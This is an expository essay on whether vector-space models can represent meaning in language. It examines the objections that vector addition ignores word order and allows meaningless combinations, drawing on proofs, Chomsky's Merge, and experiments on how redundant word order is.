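# Can vector spaces represent the meaning of language? The objections from word order and from free combination

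## Vector models of meaning and the two objections

A vector model of meaning assigns each word a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space. Words with related meanings get nearby points. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) traces the approach to the work of Gerard Salton and colleagues in the 1970s on SMART, an early search system. The large language models of 2026 still turn every word, or fragment of a word, into a vector and do their later computation on vectors.

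Words do not seem to combine the way vectors do, which raises two objections to vector models of meaning. The first concerns word order. Adding vectors in a different order gives the same sum, but "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" differ in meaning. The second concerns free combination. Any vectors in a space can be added, but "chase of the" has no meaning.

### From contexts of use to lists of numbers

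Word vectors rest on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The simplest way to exploit it is to count. One picks a set of context words, goes through a large body of text, and records how often each context word turns up in the same sentence as the word of interest. Grefenstette (2013), in *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, works through a toy case with three context words:

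| | furry | pet | stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| snake | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each row is a word vector, or embedding. Real count models use thousands of columns and adjust the raw counts so that a word like "the", which appears near almost every other word, does not dominate. Later methods such as word2vec, from 2013, instead train a small neural network, adjusting each word's vector until it predicts the neighbouring words well. These learned vectors typically have a few hundred numbers, none of which has a label like "furry".

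### What the axioms guarantee

A vector space is a set whose members can be added together and multiplied by numbers in ways that satisfy a short list of axioms. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the standard list. For lists of numbers, both operations work entry by entry. If dog = (2, 2, 1) and cat = (3, 1, 0), then dog + cat = (5, 3, 1) and 2 × dog = (4, 4, 2).

Addition is commutative, so cat + dog is also (5, 3, 1). It is also associative, meaning that grouping makes no difference, so (dog + cat) + snake and dog + (cat + snake) both equal (5, 5, 3). Adding the zero vector, (0, 0, 0), changes nothing, and every vector has an opposite that cancels it. All of these properties depend on closure, which means that the sum of any two members of the space is also a member, as is any multiple of a member.

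Because a vector space is closed under scalar multiplication, it includes the opposite of the vector for dog, (−2, −2, −1), even though no word can occur minus two times with "furry". The vectors of actual words are therefore scattered among many other points in the space, and the axioms apply equally to all of them.

### Distance, directions and addition

People who work with word vectors use the space in three ways, and the objections do not affect all three equally.

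The oldest use of word vectors is to measure similarity of meaning by distance. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the lengths of both vectors. For dog and cat that gives 8 / (3 × √10), about 0.84, compared with 0.71 for dog and snake and 0.22 for cat and snake. The method works well on real text. Turney and Pantel cite a 2003 system that correctly answered 92.5% of a set of synonym questions from an English test for foreign students, against an average of 64.5% for the human test-takers. Measuring similarity this way doesn't require adding one word's vector to another's, and once the similarities are calculated, a table of them would serve the same purpose without the vectors.

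Researchers also interpret directions in the space as properties. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". This difference roughly represents the change from male to female, so adding it to "king" gives a vector close to "queen". Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives gender and plural as the classic cases. The regularity doesn't always hold. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one popular set of word vectors, GloVe, got 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. But the regularity also appears in newer models and beyond single words. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same kind of analogy between sequences of digits, where the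 arithmetic picked out the right sequence 99.2% of the time.

The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of this idea. It holds that neural networks represent concepts, or "features", as directions in the space of their internal activity, and represent several features at once by adding the corresponding vectors. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) write this as x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where each v is the direction of one feature and each a is its strength. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features work this way, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version has known counterexamples. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

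The word "composition" can mislead in this literature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists "composition as addition" among the marks of a linear representation, but there it means that several features are present together, not that words join to make a phrase. Commutativity is right for such features, since a thing that is royal and female is also female and royal. Smolensky (1990), in *Distributed Representation of Symbolic Structure*, made the point about logical conjunction ("and"), which is commutative and associative. Vector addition could not represent conjunction if it lacked these properties.

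The remaining use of addition is as composition in the linguist's sense, where the sum of the word vectors serves as the vector of the phrase. Some way of combining word vectors is necessary because counting contexts works only for single words. Grefenstette observes that a sentence typically occurs only once in a body of text, so there are no statistics to collect, yet people understand new sentences by relating words they already know. Addition is the simplest candidate, and it has been good enough for tasks such as automated essay marking.

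A model can have a vector for each concept without the vectors adding up the way the concepts' definitions do. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tests whether the vector for a mathematical structure is a weighted sum of the vectors for the concepts in its definition (a monoid, for example, is a semigroup with an identity element). Across 14 structures, the best weighted sum accounted for about 20% of the variation in the vector, compared with 12–17% for randomly chosen concepts. Definitions in algebra are a hard test, and everyday phrases may do better.

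The two objections apply mainly to this last use. Measuring similarity by distance doesn't involve adding words together, and properties have no order, so adding them loses none. The objection from free combination does apply slightly to directions, since one can add the plural direction to "furniture" and reach a point where English has no word.

### How the objections run

Fabregat-Hernández, Palanca and Botti (2025) raise both objections in *Transparent Semantic Spaces*. They argue that a common definition of a "semantic space", as a vector space in which the distance between points indicates similarity of meaning, imposes two properties that are not intrinsic to language. The first is dimension, the number of coordinates, which somebody has to choose. The second is linear composition, which both objections concern. They grant that words combine in a way akin to the summing of vectors,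 but write that vector addition is "commutative, unlike the non-commutative nature of language". They add that "not every combination of n words forms a meaningful sentence", while any n vectors have a sum.

They judge vector spaces less harshly than the objections might suggest, calling them a strong representation of linguistic information that brings in extra properties from outside language. They prefer to define a semantic space as a table of relations between words, inside a model from category theory, and then derive word embeddings from that table. They also point out that one version of word2vec adds up the vectors of the words around a gap, ignoring their order, and still finds the most likely word to fill it.

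The objection from word order is much older. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) repeats an example that Thomas Landauer and colleagues published in 1997. In one sentence, an office worker with a drinking problem "hit the bottle". In another, made of almost the same words, an office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle. Turney and Pantel give a shorter example, "house boat" and "boat house". Adding the word vectors gives the same result for both phrases, although the first is a boat that serves as a house and the second is a house for storing boats. Turney and Pantel were reporting other people's criticism. They replied that vector models have several ways to handle order, and listed some.

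Clarke's *A Context-theoretic Framework for Compositionality in Distributional Semantics* (2011) goes further, rejecting both addition and entry-by-entry multiplication because they are commutative and language is not. In *Challenges for Distributional Compositional Semantics* (2012), Clarke calls this the most obvious of addition's several problems, since "John hit Mary" does not mean the same as "Mary hit John". Clarke adds that one cannot recover the original vectors from their sum. A year later, Grefenstette used the example "John drank wine", which has the same sum as "wine drank John".

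*What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) agrees that composition must in general be sensitive to word order, but notes that an operation that ignores order has done best in experiments. Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata compared a range of composition functions in 2008 and 2010, and the best was entry-by-entry multiplication, which is commutative. Their phrases were short, such as a noun with its verb, and left little room for confusing who did what to whom. The result therefore shows that an operation that ignores order can do best on the tests available at the time, but not that order is unimportant.

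The free-combination objection has less direct precedents. Grefenstette's second objection to addition is a different one, that sums jumble the meanings of words together as sentences grow, when context ought to make each word less ambiguous. A closer forerunner is Clarke's *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020), which expects the model to give some combinations of words the zero vector. Clarke's example is the ungrammatical "The box is shape", which contrasts with "The box is square" because "square" can be an adjective and "shape" cannot.

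### Faithful to what?

Both objections rely on a standard that a good representation should meet, and mathematicians call a strict version of this standard "faithful". Suppose f maps each string of words to a vector, and ∗ is some way of combining two vectors. Then f is a faithful representation if f(st) = f(s) ∗ f(t) for all strings s and t, where st is s joined to t, and if f gives different strings different vectors. Smolensky's definition is slightly different. It requires that different structures get different vectors and that no structure gets the zero vector, but it has no condition on the combining operation.

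Much depends on whether "different things" means different strings or different meanings. A map that is faithful to strings gives every distinct string of words its own vector. A map that is faithful to meanings gives two strings the same vector exactly when they mean the same. No map can do both, because different strings can have the same meaning. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" describe the same event, so a map faithful to meanings must give them the same vector even though they are different strings.

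Each objection depends on whether the vectors are meant to represent strings or meanings. A plain sum gives "s t" and "t s" the same vector. If the vectors represent strings, this is an error for every pair of different words, because the two orders are always different strings. If they represent meanings, it is an error only where changing the order changes the meaning, and how often that happens is a question about actual languages. The objection from free combination arises only if the vectors represent meanings. Any words can be put in a row to form a string, so strings are closed under combination just as vectors are.

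### The premises laid out

The objection from word order runs as follows:

1. The sum of a set of vectors is the same in whatever order one adds them.
2. A vector model represents a phrase by the sum of the vectors of its words.
3. Some phrases consist of the same words in a different order and differ in meaning.
4. An adequate model gives different representations to phrases that differ in meaning.
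5. Therefore a vector model is not an adequate model of meaning.

The objection from free combination has a similar shape:

1. Any n vectors in a vector space have a sum, and the sum belongs to the space.
2. The sum of the vectors of n words represents the combination of those words.
3. Many combinations of n words mean nothing.
4. An adequate model has no representation for a combination of words that means nothing.
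5. Therefore a vector model is not an adequate model of meaning.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects either conclusion must reject one of its premises. Fabregat-Hernández and colleagues state the first and third premises of each argument, and they come close to the second when they compare combining words to summing vectors. They don't state the fourth premise or draw the conclusion in this strong form, but they need something like that premise for the mismatch they describe to count as a fault rather than a curiosity. In the free-combination argument, the fourth premise is open to doubt because Clarke assigns "The box is shape" the zero vector and uses it to mark the absence of meaning.

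## Why a plain sum of word vectors loses word order

The objection from word order rests on the claim that a sum of word vectors is the same whatever order the words are in. This holds for vectors of any length, however a model learned them. The proof also shows how much information a sum can keep about a sentence.

### Strings and sums

Joining two finite strings of words from a vocabulary end to end, or concatenating them, always gives another such string. Concatenation is associative, since joining "dogs chase" to "cats" gives the same string as joining "dogs" to "chase cats". Joining the empty string to any string leaves that string unchanged. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an element that changes nothing, and the strings over a vocabulary, including the empty string, form the free monoid on that vocabulary. "Free" means that two strings are equal only if these rules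 make them equal, so each string breaks up into words in exactly one way. For example, "dogs cats" and "cats dogs" are different strings.

Suppose that f gives each string a vector and turns concatenation into addition, so that f(st) = f(s) + f(t) for all strings s and t.

1. The empty string gets the zero vector. Joining it to itself gives the empty string again, so f(empty) = f(empty) + f(empty), and subtracting f(empty) from both sides leaves zero.
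2. Splitting off one word at a time gives f(w₁w₂…wₙ) = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ).
3. Addition is commutative and associative, so one can gather the repeated words together. If each word w occurs n(w) times in s, then f(s) is the sum of n(w) × f(w) over the whole vocabulary.
4. The formula in step 3 contains only word counts. Two strings with the same words in a different order have the same counts, so they get the same vector.

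The converse also holds. For any choice of word vectors, the formula in step 3 defines a map that turns concatenation into addition. The maps that turn concatenation into addition are therefore exactly the plain sums of word vectors, and none of them gives every string a different vector if the vocabulary has at least two words.

In two dimensions, let dogs = (2, 1), chase = (1, 3) and cats = (1, 2). Adding from left to right, "dogs chase" gives (3, 4) and "dogs chase cats" gives (4, 6). "Cats chase" gives (2, 5), and "cats chase dogs" also gives (4, 6). With 1,000 numbers in each vector, the two totals are still equal in every position.

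Three different words can be put in 6 orders and ten in 3,628,800, and in each case every order has the same vector sum. Repeated words lower the count. "The dog bit the man" has 60 distinct orders rather than 120, because swapping the two copies of "the" changes nothing. Most of these orders are not English sentences, so the sum gives one vector to far more strings than meanings.

Averaging also loses word order, because it divides the sum by the number of words, and neither changes when the words are reordered. Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, call averaging the most common way to combine word vectors. An average loses length as well, since "dogs chase cats" written twice has the same average as "dogs chase cats" written once.

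### What a sum keeps

Step 3 shows that a string's vector depends only on its bag of words. Whether different bags get different vectors depends on the word vectors. Suppose each word gets a single number, with dogs = 1, cats = 2 and chase = 3. Then "dogs cats" has the sum 3, the same as "chase" alone. A better choice of numbers gives every bag a different sum, even in one dimension.

Let dogs = log 2, chase = log 3 and cats = log 5, and give every further word the logarithm of the next prime number. Because log a + log b = log ab, each sum is the logarithm of a product of primes:

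| String | Product of primes | Sum of (natural) logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| dogs chase cats | 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 | 3.401 |
| cats chase dogs | 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 | 3.401 |
| dogs chase dogs | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 2.485 |
| cats chase cats | 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 | 4.317 |

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order of the factors. So if "dogs" is 2, "chase" is 3 and "cats" is 5, the product 30 can come only from one "dogs", one "chase" and one "cats", and 12 only from two "dogs" and one "chase". The product therefore determines which words were used and how many times, but not their order.

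*On the Injectivity of Elementary Symmetric Partitions and the Multiset Recovery Problem* (2026) states the same fact as an isomorphism, which is an exact match between two systems. Each whole number corresponds to the list of exponents in its prime factorization, and these exponents are the word counts. Listing the exponents of 2, 3 and 5 in order, 12 = 2² × 3 becomes (2, 1, 0) and 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 becomes (1, 1, 1). Multiplying the two numbers gives 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, and adding their lists gives the list for 360, (3, 2, 1).

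An earlier construction gives the nth item the number 1/4ⁿ. Different sets then have different sums, but different bags can have the same sum. For example, four copies of the second item add up to one copy of the first (4 × 1/16 = 1/4). Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, fix this by using the negative logarithms of primes instead. *Learning Aggregation Functions* (2020) proves that random numbers also work: if each item gets a random number between 0 and 1, all finite bags have different sums with probability one. Two given bags have the same sum only if the random numbers satisfy one particular equation exactly, which has probability zero, and there are only countably many pairs of bags.

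This method requires high numerical precision. The logarithms of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 differ by only about a millionth, and the gaps shrink as sentences get longer. No choice of numbers avoids the problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 2.7 × 10⁴⁰ different bags of ten words, but a 64-bit number can take at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, so some bags must share a value. Telling them all apart takes about 135 bits.

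Wagstaff and colleagues give a more extreme example, using the 1/4ⁿ construction with small greyscale images in place of words. There are so many possible images that adding one to a set can change the sum by one part in 4 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which no real computer could detect. The logarithms of primes are also useless for measuring similarity, since "dogs" and "chase" would be close together only because their primes, 2 and 3, are close.

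Adding dimensions reduces the problem. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that a sum over M real-valued items needs at least M dimensions if a continuous function of it is to reproduce every continuous, order-independent function of those items. With M − 1 dimensions, the worst error for some functions is no smaller than that of always guessing the same number. Words come from a finite list, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but sums of ordinary word vectors also preserve the contents of longer bags of words when the vectors have more dimensions.

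Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, tested this on trained embeddings. They averaged the vectors of several words, then searched a dictionary for a small set of words whose weighted vectors add up to that average. With 300-dimensional vectors and a dictionary of 100,000 words, they could recover 36 words exactly, more than most sentences contain. Picking the words nearest to the average recovered only 2. They also recovered all 90 entries in Wikipedia's list of fruits from a single 600-dimensional vector.

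These results qualify Clarke's complaint that one cannot recover the original vectors from their sum. Any vector can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, but far fewer of those ways use only vectors from a known dictionary. With the dictionary, a reader can often recover the whole bag of words from a sum, but not their order, because every order gives the same sum.

### Grouping and entry-by-entry multiplication

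A sum also loses grouping, because addition is associative. The phrase "old men and women" can be read as (old men) and women, where the women may be any age, or as old (men and women), where everyone is old. Both groupings give the same sum.

Strings don't record grouping either. "Old men and women" is the same string whether "old" describes only the men or both the men and the women, because concatenation is associative. A map could therefore represent strings accurately and still give both readings the same vector. Loss of grouping counts against a sum only if vectors are supposed to represent meanings.

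Entry-by-entry multiplication, the commutative operation that did best in Mitchell and Lapata's experiments, loses both order and grouping. With the vectors above, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" both give (2, 6). When all the entries are positive, taking logarithms turns the operation into addition.

Weights don't make componentwise multiplication sensitive to word order. Grefenstette points out that multiplying one vector by α and the other by β only multiplies the result by αβ, whichever word comes first. Grefenstette also notes that a zero in any of the vectors puts a zero in the same position in the product, so long sentences tend toward the zero vector. In the toy table with columns "furry", "pet" and "stroke", cat is (3, 1, 0) and snake is (0, 2, 2), so their product is (0, 2, 0), which is zero in two of the three columns.

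### Weighted sums

A sum of two word vectors depends on word order if the first and second words get different weights. Suppose house = (2, 1) and boat = (1, 4), and a first word u and a second word v combine as 0.4u + 0.6v. Then "house boat" is (1.4, 2.8) and "boat house" is (1.6, 2.2). The two results differ by 0.2(v − u), which is zero only when the two words have the same vector.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the weighted rule no longer turns concatenation into addition. The plain sum for "house boat" is (3, 5), and the weighted rule gives something else. Nor can any useful map turn concatenation into the weighted rule. Suppose f(st) = 0.4f(s) + 0.6f(t) for all strings, and take three strings a, b and c. Joining a to b first gives

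0.16f(a) + 0.24f(b) + 0.6f(c),

while joining b to c first gives

0.4f(a) + 0.24f(b) + 0.36f(c).

Concatenation is associative, so both must be the vector of the same string abc. Equating them gives f(a) = f(c), and since a and c could be any strings, f sends every string to the same vector. To use the weighted rule on longer phrases, we have to specify how the words group, and different groupings give different vectors. That may be an advantage for a phrase like "old men and women", whose meaning depends on the grouping.

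An operation can be sensitive to order without being sensitive to grouping, and vice versa. For example, averaging vectors two at a time ignores the order within each pair but gives different results under different groupings.

| Operation | Does swapping the two items change the result? | Does regrouping change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | no | no |
| Entry-by-entry multiplication | no | no |
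| Averaging two at a time | no | yes |
| Concatenation of strings | yes | no |
| 0.4u + 0.6v | yes | yes |

Longer phrases can instead use one fixed weight for each position. But with weights of 1, 2 and 3, "dogs dogs cats" and "cats cats dogs" both come out as 3 × dogs + 3 × cats. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on avoid this clash because each total can come from only one set of positions. These weights double with every word, though, so the problem of precision returns.

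Grefenstette doubts that weights based on position capture syntax, because "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" should get similar vectors although the nouns swap places. Weights based on word class would give "dog" and "man" the same weight, which loses the order again. Grefenstette also reports that an attempt to learn the weights by regression had little success beyond minor cases such as adjective-noun pairs.

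### Relations as differences

The algebra of addition also limits which relations between words, such as the step from "king" to "queen", can be represented as directions. *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (Dai, 2020) shows that vector differences cannot represent every relation between pairs of words. Dai calls the claim that they can the word2vec conjecture, though Mikolov et al., who created word2vec, never made it.

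Dai defines a relation as a set of ordered pairs of words. For example, the relation "next weekday" contains (Monday, Tuesday) and (Sunday, Monday). A relation-as-vector representation gives each word a vector so that the difference between the two words' vectors is the same for every pair in a relation. This difference is the relation's vector. A set of relations is "well-represented" if different relations have different vectors.

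The theorem concerns relations that return every word to itself when applied enough times. The smallest number of times needed is the relation's order, which is 7 for "next weekday". A relation of order 1 is trivial because it pairs each word only with itself. Dai proves that if a set of relations contains one whose order is finite and greater than 1, no relation-as-vector representation over a field of characteristic 0 can represent the set well. A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and characteristic 0 means that adding 1 to itself never gives 0. The real and complex numbers both qualify.

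The proof is short for weekdays. Let d be the vector for "next weekday", so that Tuesday = Monday + d, Wednesday = Monday + 2d, and so on. Seven steps lead back to Monday, so Monday = Monday + 7d, which gives 7d = 0 and d = 0. All seven days then have the same vector, and "next weekday" has the same vector as "two weekdays later". Under the theorem, the relations formed by repeating "next weekday" become indistinguishable, so it assumes that the set contains them. Months and hours also loop, and so do antonyms. The opposite of "hot" is "cold" and the opposite of "cold" is "hot", so if d is the vector for "opposite", 2d = 0.

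The conjecture still fails if the differences only have to be approximately equal. The seven differences from one day of the week to the next add up to exactly zero, so their average is zero. They can all be close to a common vector d only if d is about as small as the errors.

Trained embeddings are only approximate in any case. *SeVeN* (2018) points out that the differences Rome − Italy, Paris − France and Dublin − Ireland are similar to each other, but also to the differences between many pairs of words that are not a capital and its country. Classifiers trained on such differences tend to produce many false positives.

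A vector space can contain seven distinct points for the days without contradicting Dai's theorem. Some language models arrange the days in a circle, where the step to the next day is a rotation rather than a fixed difference. One of Dai's remedies also uses rotation, multiplying by a complex number that turns a point through one seventh of a circle. Another is to represent relations as matrices.

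Representing relations as vector differences also makes them commute, which is the same defect that makes sums lose word order. Following one relation and then another means adding their vectors. If m is the vector for "mother of" and f the vector for "father of", then a person's mother's father and father's mother both get the person's vector plus m + f, even though one is a man and the other is a woman. Dai's example is travel on a globe, where going ten miles east and then ten miles north does not lead to the same place as going north first.

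### What a defender can reject

The proof that sums lose word order is correct, but the equation f(st) = f(s) + f(t) combines several assumptions about language, and a defender of vector models can reject any of them.

A defender of vector spaces can deny that composition is addition. *Should Semantic Vector Composition be Explicit?* (Widdows, Howell and Cohen, 2021) notes that the sum has long been the standard operation in search systems, but that is a matter of convenience. Mitchell and Lapata write composition as p = f(u, v, R, K), where u and v are the parts, R is the syntactic relation between them, and K is the listener's knowledge. Addition ignores R and K. An operation that uses R can distinguish the dogs that chase from the dogs that the cats chase, and one that depends on order, such as matrix multiplication, can distinguish the two strings.

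Other evidence against addition has nothing to do with word order. According to *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), Paperno and Baroni compared the sum of an adjective's and a noun's vectors with a vector counted directly from uses of the whole phrase. The vectors' entries measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more often words occur together than chance would predict. The sum was too high in 92% of the examples.

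A defender can also keep addition but first mark each word with its position or role, so that "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" have different vectors. By the same proof, the marked words have the same sum in any order, but this does no harm when the marks record who chases whom. The marking can itself be linear. One method shuffles the entries of a vector in a fixed way, and Widdows and colleagues point out that every such shuffle is linear, so a model can keep order using only linear operations. But the marked versions of a word must still be related to each other. Otherwise, as Mitchell and Lapata observe, the model would not capture that "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are about the same two people.

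The remaining assumption is that a word has the same vector in every context. Mitchell and Lapata give a reason to doubt this. John can be a good neighbor and a lawyer without being a good lawyer, because the meaning of "good" shifts with the noun. If the vector for "dogs" likewise depends on the rest of the sentence, it can differ between "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", and then even the plain sums for the two sentences can differ. Modern language models compute context-dependent vectors like these.

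## How much meaning depends on word order

The objection from word order requires only that some phrases change meaning when their words are reordered. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" are enough to show this, even though other phrases keep their meaning when reordered. Those other phrases do affect how often a plain sum of word vectors goes wrong, and some of them suggest that the difference between the two sentences about dogs and cats is not order itself.

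### Names, lists, stories and Latin

Word order matters most when either participant could have performed the action. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, give the example "Ray helped Lu", which differs from "Lu helped Ray" only in order. Linguists call such clauses reversible. "The dog chewed the bone" is not reversible, because anyone who heard "dog", "chewed" and "bone" in any order would know that the dog did the chewing.

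In lists joined by "and", order usually makes no difference. "Tea and coffee" names the same drinks as "coffee and tea", so adding the word vectors correctly gives both phrases the same vector. But "They married and had a child" suggests a different sequence of events from "They had a child and married". Many philosophers, following Paul Grice, hold that the listener infers the sequence and that it is not part of the sentence's literal meaning, since the speaker can add "but not in that order" without contradiction. If they are right, a model of literal meaning should treat the two sentences alike.

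The order of sentences can also affect meaning. "She took the medicine. She fell ill" tells a different story from "She fell ill. She took the medicine", although each sentence means the same in both. Adding the two sentence vectors gives the same result for both stories. Swapping the sentences in a description, such as "The door is red. The garden has a pond", doesn't change its meaning, and if a story includes dates, the reader can put the events back in order.

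Some languages use word forms to mark who did what. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) lists Hungarian, Japanese and Latin among the languages with flexible word order, and English and Chinese among those with strict order. In Latin, "canis felem videt" means "the dog sees the cat". "Canis" marks the dog as subject and "felem" marks the cat as object, so "felem canis videt" and "videt canis felem" mean the same, apart from emphasis. To say that the cat sees the dog, a speaker changes the endings: "canem feles videt". If a model has a separate vector for each word form, the sums canis + felem + videt and canem + feles + videt differ, as the meanings do. For this sentence, a plain sum represents meaning better than an operation that gives each of the six word orders a different vector.

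Even with case endings, addition can give the same sum for sentences with different meanings. Latin neuter nouns have the same form as subject and as object, so "animal monstrum videt" can mean that the animal sees the monster or the reverse. Sentences with two clauses are a bigger problem. "Canis felem videt et mus avem audit" means "the dog sees the cat and the mouse hears the bird". The same words in the same forms also make "canis avem audit et mus felem videt", where the dog hears the bird and the mouse sees the cat. The endings show that the dog and the mouse are subjects, but not which verb each belongs to. Speakers show that mainly by keeping the words of a clause together, and a sum loses this grouping.

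### Merge: grouping without order

Noam Chomsky's recent theory of syntax leaves word order out of sentence structure. Its basic operation, Merge, takes two items, each a word or a phrase, and forms the set containing both. Merging "chase" and "cats" gives {chase, cats}, which is the same set as {cats, chase}. Merging the result with "dogs" gives {dogs, {chase, cats}}. According to *Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain* (2025), Chomsky introduced this "free symmetric Merge" around 2013, and Matilde Marcolli, Chomsky and Robert Berwick gave it a precise mathematical form in 2023.

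*Old and New Minimalism* (2023) describes the structures that Merge builds as the free commutative non-associative magma on the words. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two members into another member. Here the operation is commutative, so Merge(a, b) = Merge(b, a), but regrouping generally changes the result, so {a, {b, c}} and {{a, b}, c} are different. "Free" means that the only equalities are those that follow from commutativity. Each structure can be drawn as a binary tree with no left-to-right order, like a hanging mobile whose arms can swing round without changing what hangs from what.

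Left-to-right order comes later, in externalization, when a speaker turns the structure into a sequence of sounds or signs. An English speaker puts the verb before its object and a Japanese speaker puts it after, but on this theory both may start from the same unordered structure. In older versions of Chomsky's theory, Merge combined trees that already had a left and a right. *Old and New Minimalism* proves that the two accounts cannot both hold consistently. Suppose a rule O gives every unordered tree an order, so that ordering a merged tree is the same as ordering its two parts and placing them side by side. Then Merge(a, b) becomes [O(a) O(b)] and Merge(b, a) becomes [O(b) O(a)]. These are the same tree before ordering, so they must be the same after it, which requires O(a) = O(b). Every tree would then get the same ordered form T, and T would have to equal [T T], which is impossible because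 [T T] is twice the size of T. A rule for order must therefore treat the two parts differently, for instance by checking which is the verb.

If this theory is right, the operation that builds sentence structure is itself commutative, so the usual objection to addition, that it is commutative, is about the wrong property. Addition still fails. Suppose f turns Merge into addition, so that f({a, b}) = f(a) + f(b). Then {dogs, {chase, cats}} and {cats, {chase, dogs}} both map to dogs + chase + cats. The sentences differ in which noun joins the verb first, and that difference is lost because addition is associative.

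Averaging two vectors at a time ignores order but not grouping, so it gives "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" different vectors in this example. With dogs = (2, 1), chase = (1, 3) and cats = (1, 2), averaging "chase" and "cats" gives (1, 2.5), and averaging that with "dogs" gives (1.5, 1.75). Averaging "chase" and "dogs" first, and then averaging the result with "cats", gives (1.25, 2). Averaging is still not faithful to Merge. In {{old, dogs}, {chase, cats}} and {{old, cats}, {chase, dogs}} each word has a weight of one quarter, so "old dogs chase cats" and "old cats chase dogs" get the same vector.

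Merge can be represented in a vector space, as long as it isn't represented as addition. *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge* (2023) constructs a vector space with one dimension for each possible tree, where Merge is a multiplication that is commutative but not associative. Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick also propose a larger algebra, borrowed from quantum field theory, for workspaces, which are the collections of trees under construction. *Does Merge Form a Hopf Algebra?* (2026) treats that proposal as a working hypothesis. The argument about sums needs only the claim about single trees, that Merge ignores order and keeps grouping.

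### How often listeners need order

Mahowald and colleagues tested how well people can tell who did what in English and Russian clauses without grammatical cues such as word order. They reduced clauses from ordinary text to the verb, subject noun and object noun, and removed endings that would give the roles away. People saw the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog", and picked the subject. They chose correctly in 88–90% of cases in four English experiments and in 86.7% in a Russian one. A small neural network given only word vectors had a median accuracy of 87% on texts in 30 languages, though its nouns kept their case endings in languages that have them.

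They conclude that order or endings are necessary in at most 10–15% of such clauses. That figure may be too low, since people who guess are right half the time. In the first English experiment, at least one reader in five chose the wrong noun for about a fifth of the clauses. But readers saw no surrounding text, which would have settled some of these cases.

People made the fewest errors when a clause fit the usual expectation that a living thing acts on a lifeless one, as in "guys cooked food", and the most when the roles were reversed. Clauses with two living participants, such as "Petrarch meets Laura", fell in between and made up about 10% of the English sample. Clauses in which a lifeless subject acts on a living object made up another 5%. These cases are not marginal, since much of what people say to each other is about what someone did to someone else.

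The experiment left out clauses containing a pronoun, which made up 85% of the English clauses with an object. Pronouns often show whether they are the subject or the object, as "they" and "them" do. After checking a sample, Mahowald and colleagues estimate that word order is redundant in about 95% of English clauses when pronouns are included, and in about 98% of Russian clauses when words keep their endings. They warn that these figures cover only a verb with its subject and object, and that longer sentences would be harder to work out without word order.

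English speakers nevertheless follow the order rule even where it adds nothing. Mahowald and colleagues explain that order works as a signal only if speakers use it consistently. Suppose English speakers put the subject first 70% of the time and the object first the other 30%, and that dogs bite men 20 times as often as men bite dogs. When a listener hears "man bit dog", the odds are then more than eight to one (20 × 0.3 to 0.7) that the dog was the biter. A strict rule lets the speaker report that the man bit the dog, so a language may need the rule even if it is redundant in most sentences.

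Word order is harder to recover for whole sentences than for three-word clauses. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model could recover a sentence's word order from its bag of words. Their method starts with a random order, cuts it into pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the new version if GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns it a higher probability. In a separate test, they gave GPT-2 ordinary text followed by seven words in unknown order. GPT-2 assigned the true order the highest probability of the 5,040 possible orders 83% of the time.

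They then tested BERT, a Google model from 2018, on a collection of language tasks called GLUE. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 83.7% on normal text and 65.5% on randomly ordered text. After GPT-2 had put the words in their most probable order, the score rose to 79.4%. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which depends directly on word order, BERT scored 58.2 on normal text, 0.4 on randomly ordered text and 39.2 on text reordered by GPT-2.

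Recovery gets worse as sentences get longer. Three people compared reconstructed Wikipedia sentences with the originals. They rated more than half of the pairs as similar or identical in meaning when the sentences had fewer than 20 words, but the share dropped sharply for longer sentences. In one reconstruction, the roles were reversed: the original described an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin, and the reconstruction had Marx and Lenin furthering a thesis of Mao's. Whitammer and colleagues caution that their results are for English only.

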